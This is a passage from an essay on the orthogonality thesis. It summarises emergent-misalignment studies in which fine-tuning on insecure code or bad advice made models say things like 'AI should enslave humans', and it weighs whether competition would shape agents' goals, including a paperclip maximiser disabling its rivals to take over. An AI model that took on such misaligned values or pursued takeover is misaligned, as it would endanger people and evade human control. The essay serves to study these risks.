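Other researchers have changed a model's values and observed the effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and got code with a security flaw, without any warning about it. None of the examples mentioned ethics or politics.

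They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, they classed about 20 percent of its answers as misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers. The trained model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

A model trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a class on security. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The model that did change seems to have learned to behave like an assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code, and such an assistant would probably do other harmful things too.

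Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got stronger effects in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, although 99 percent were still coherent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse the misalignment.

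These experiments are hard to reconcile with the view that a language model's intelligence depends on its good values. A small amount of training made the models behave much worse, but they could still understand questions and answer them fluently. Heylighen can fairly say that most of the answers were still acceptable, and that human writing does seem to give models decent values by default. But because 6,000 examples can disturb that default, it comes from how people usually train these systems, and intelligence doesn't require it.

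The experiments show that a model's values can be connected. When the researchers changed how the models behaved in one narrow area, the models' answers about quite different things changed too. This suggests that trainers may not be able to adjust each of a model's ends separately, but the independence claim doesn't imply that they can. In these experiments, the connected values could be bad as easily as good.

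### Which ends competition would favour

People chose the values in those experiments. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis think that competition between agents would eventually determine what agents value. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that every agent has only one ultimate goal, which is to exist in a competitive world. An apple tree, for example, produces fruit because that has helped its genes to survive. But this argument confuses what selection favours with what an agent wants. An apple tree doesn't want anything, and plenty of people care more about a cause than about staying alive or having children.

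*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality and that a paperclip maximiser is possible. But it argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to beat those with a fixed and trivial goal. Unlike its rivals, a paperclip maximiser has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable.

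This is the kind of efficiency penalty Christiano had in mind, and it matters more the longer the competition lasts. If paperclip makers start with the same resources as their competitors but fall behind by 1 percent each year, they will have less than 1 percent of the total after 500 years.

Valuing something other than growth might also put an agent at almost no disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser could put all its effort into growing and decide what counts as a paperclip only when it was ready to make some. The essay acknowledges this reply, but says that an agent's motives also have to survive reflection and unexpected situations. If the competition never ended, the maximiser might never make a paperclip, and observers could not distinguish it from an agent that wanted power for its own sake. Selection would then have determined such agents' behaviour but not their goals.

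The essay also argues that an agent clever enough to take over the world would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the agent could notice and not care. People who know that they love their children because of how their ancestors evolved don't usually love them any less.

Competition also may not favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful. If simple programs could replicate using almost no resources and copy each other's useful features, huge numbers of them might outcompete a few very intelligent programs.

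In the essay, the crucial objection is that an agent with a trivial goal might need to win only once, if it could then disable all its rivals. The essay replies that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it couldn't foresee, so it could never stop being intelligent. This seems right, but it only gives the agent a reason to value intelligence as a means. A paperclip maximiser with no rivals left could use any resources it didn't need for its own security to make paperclips.
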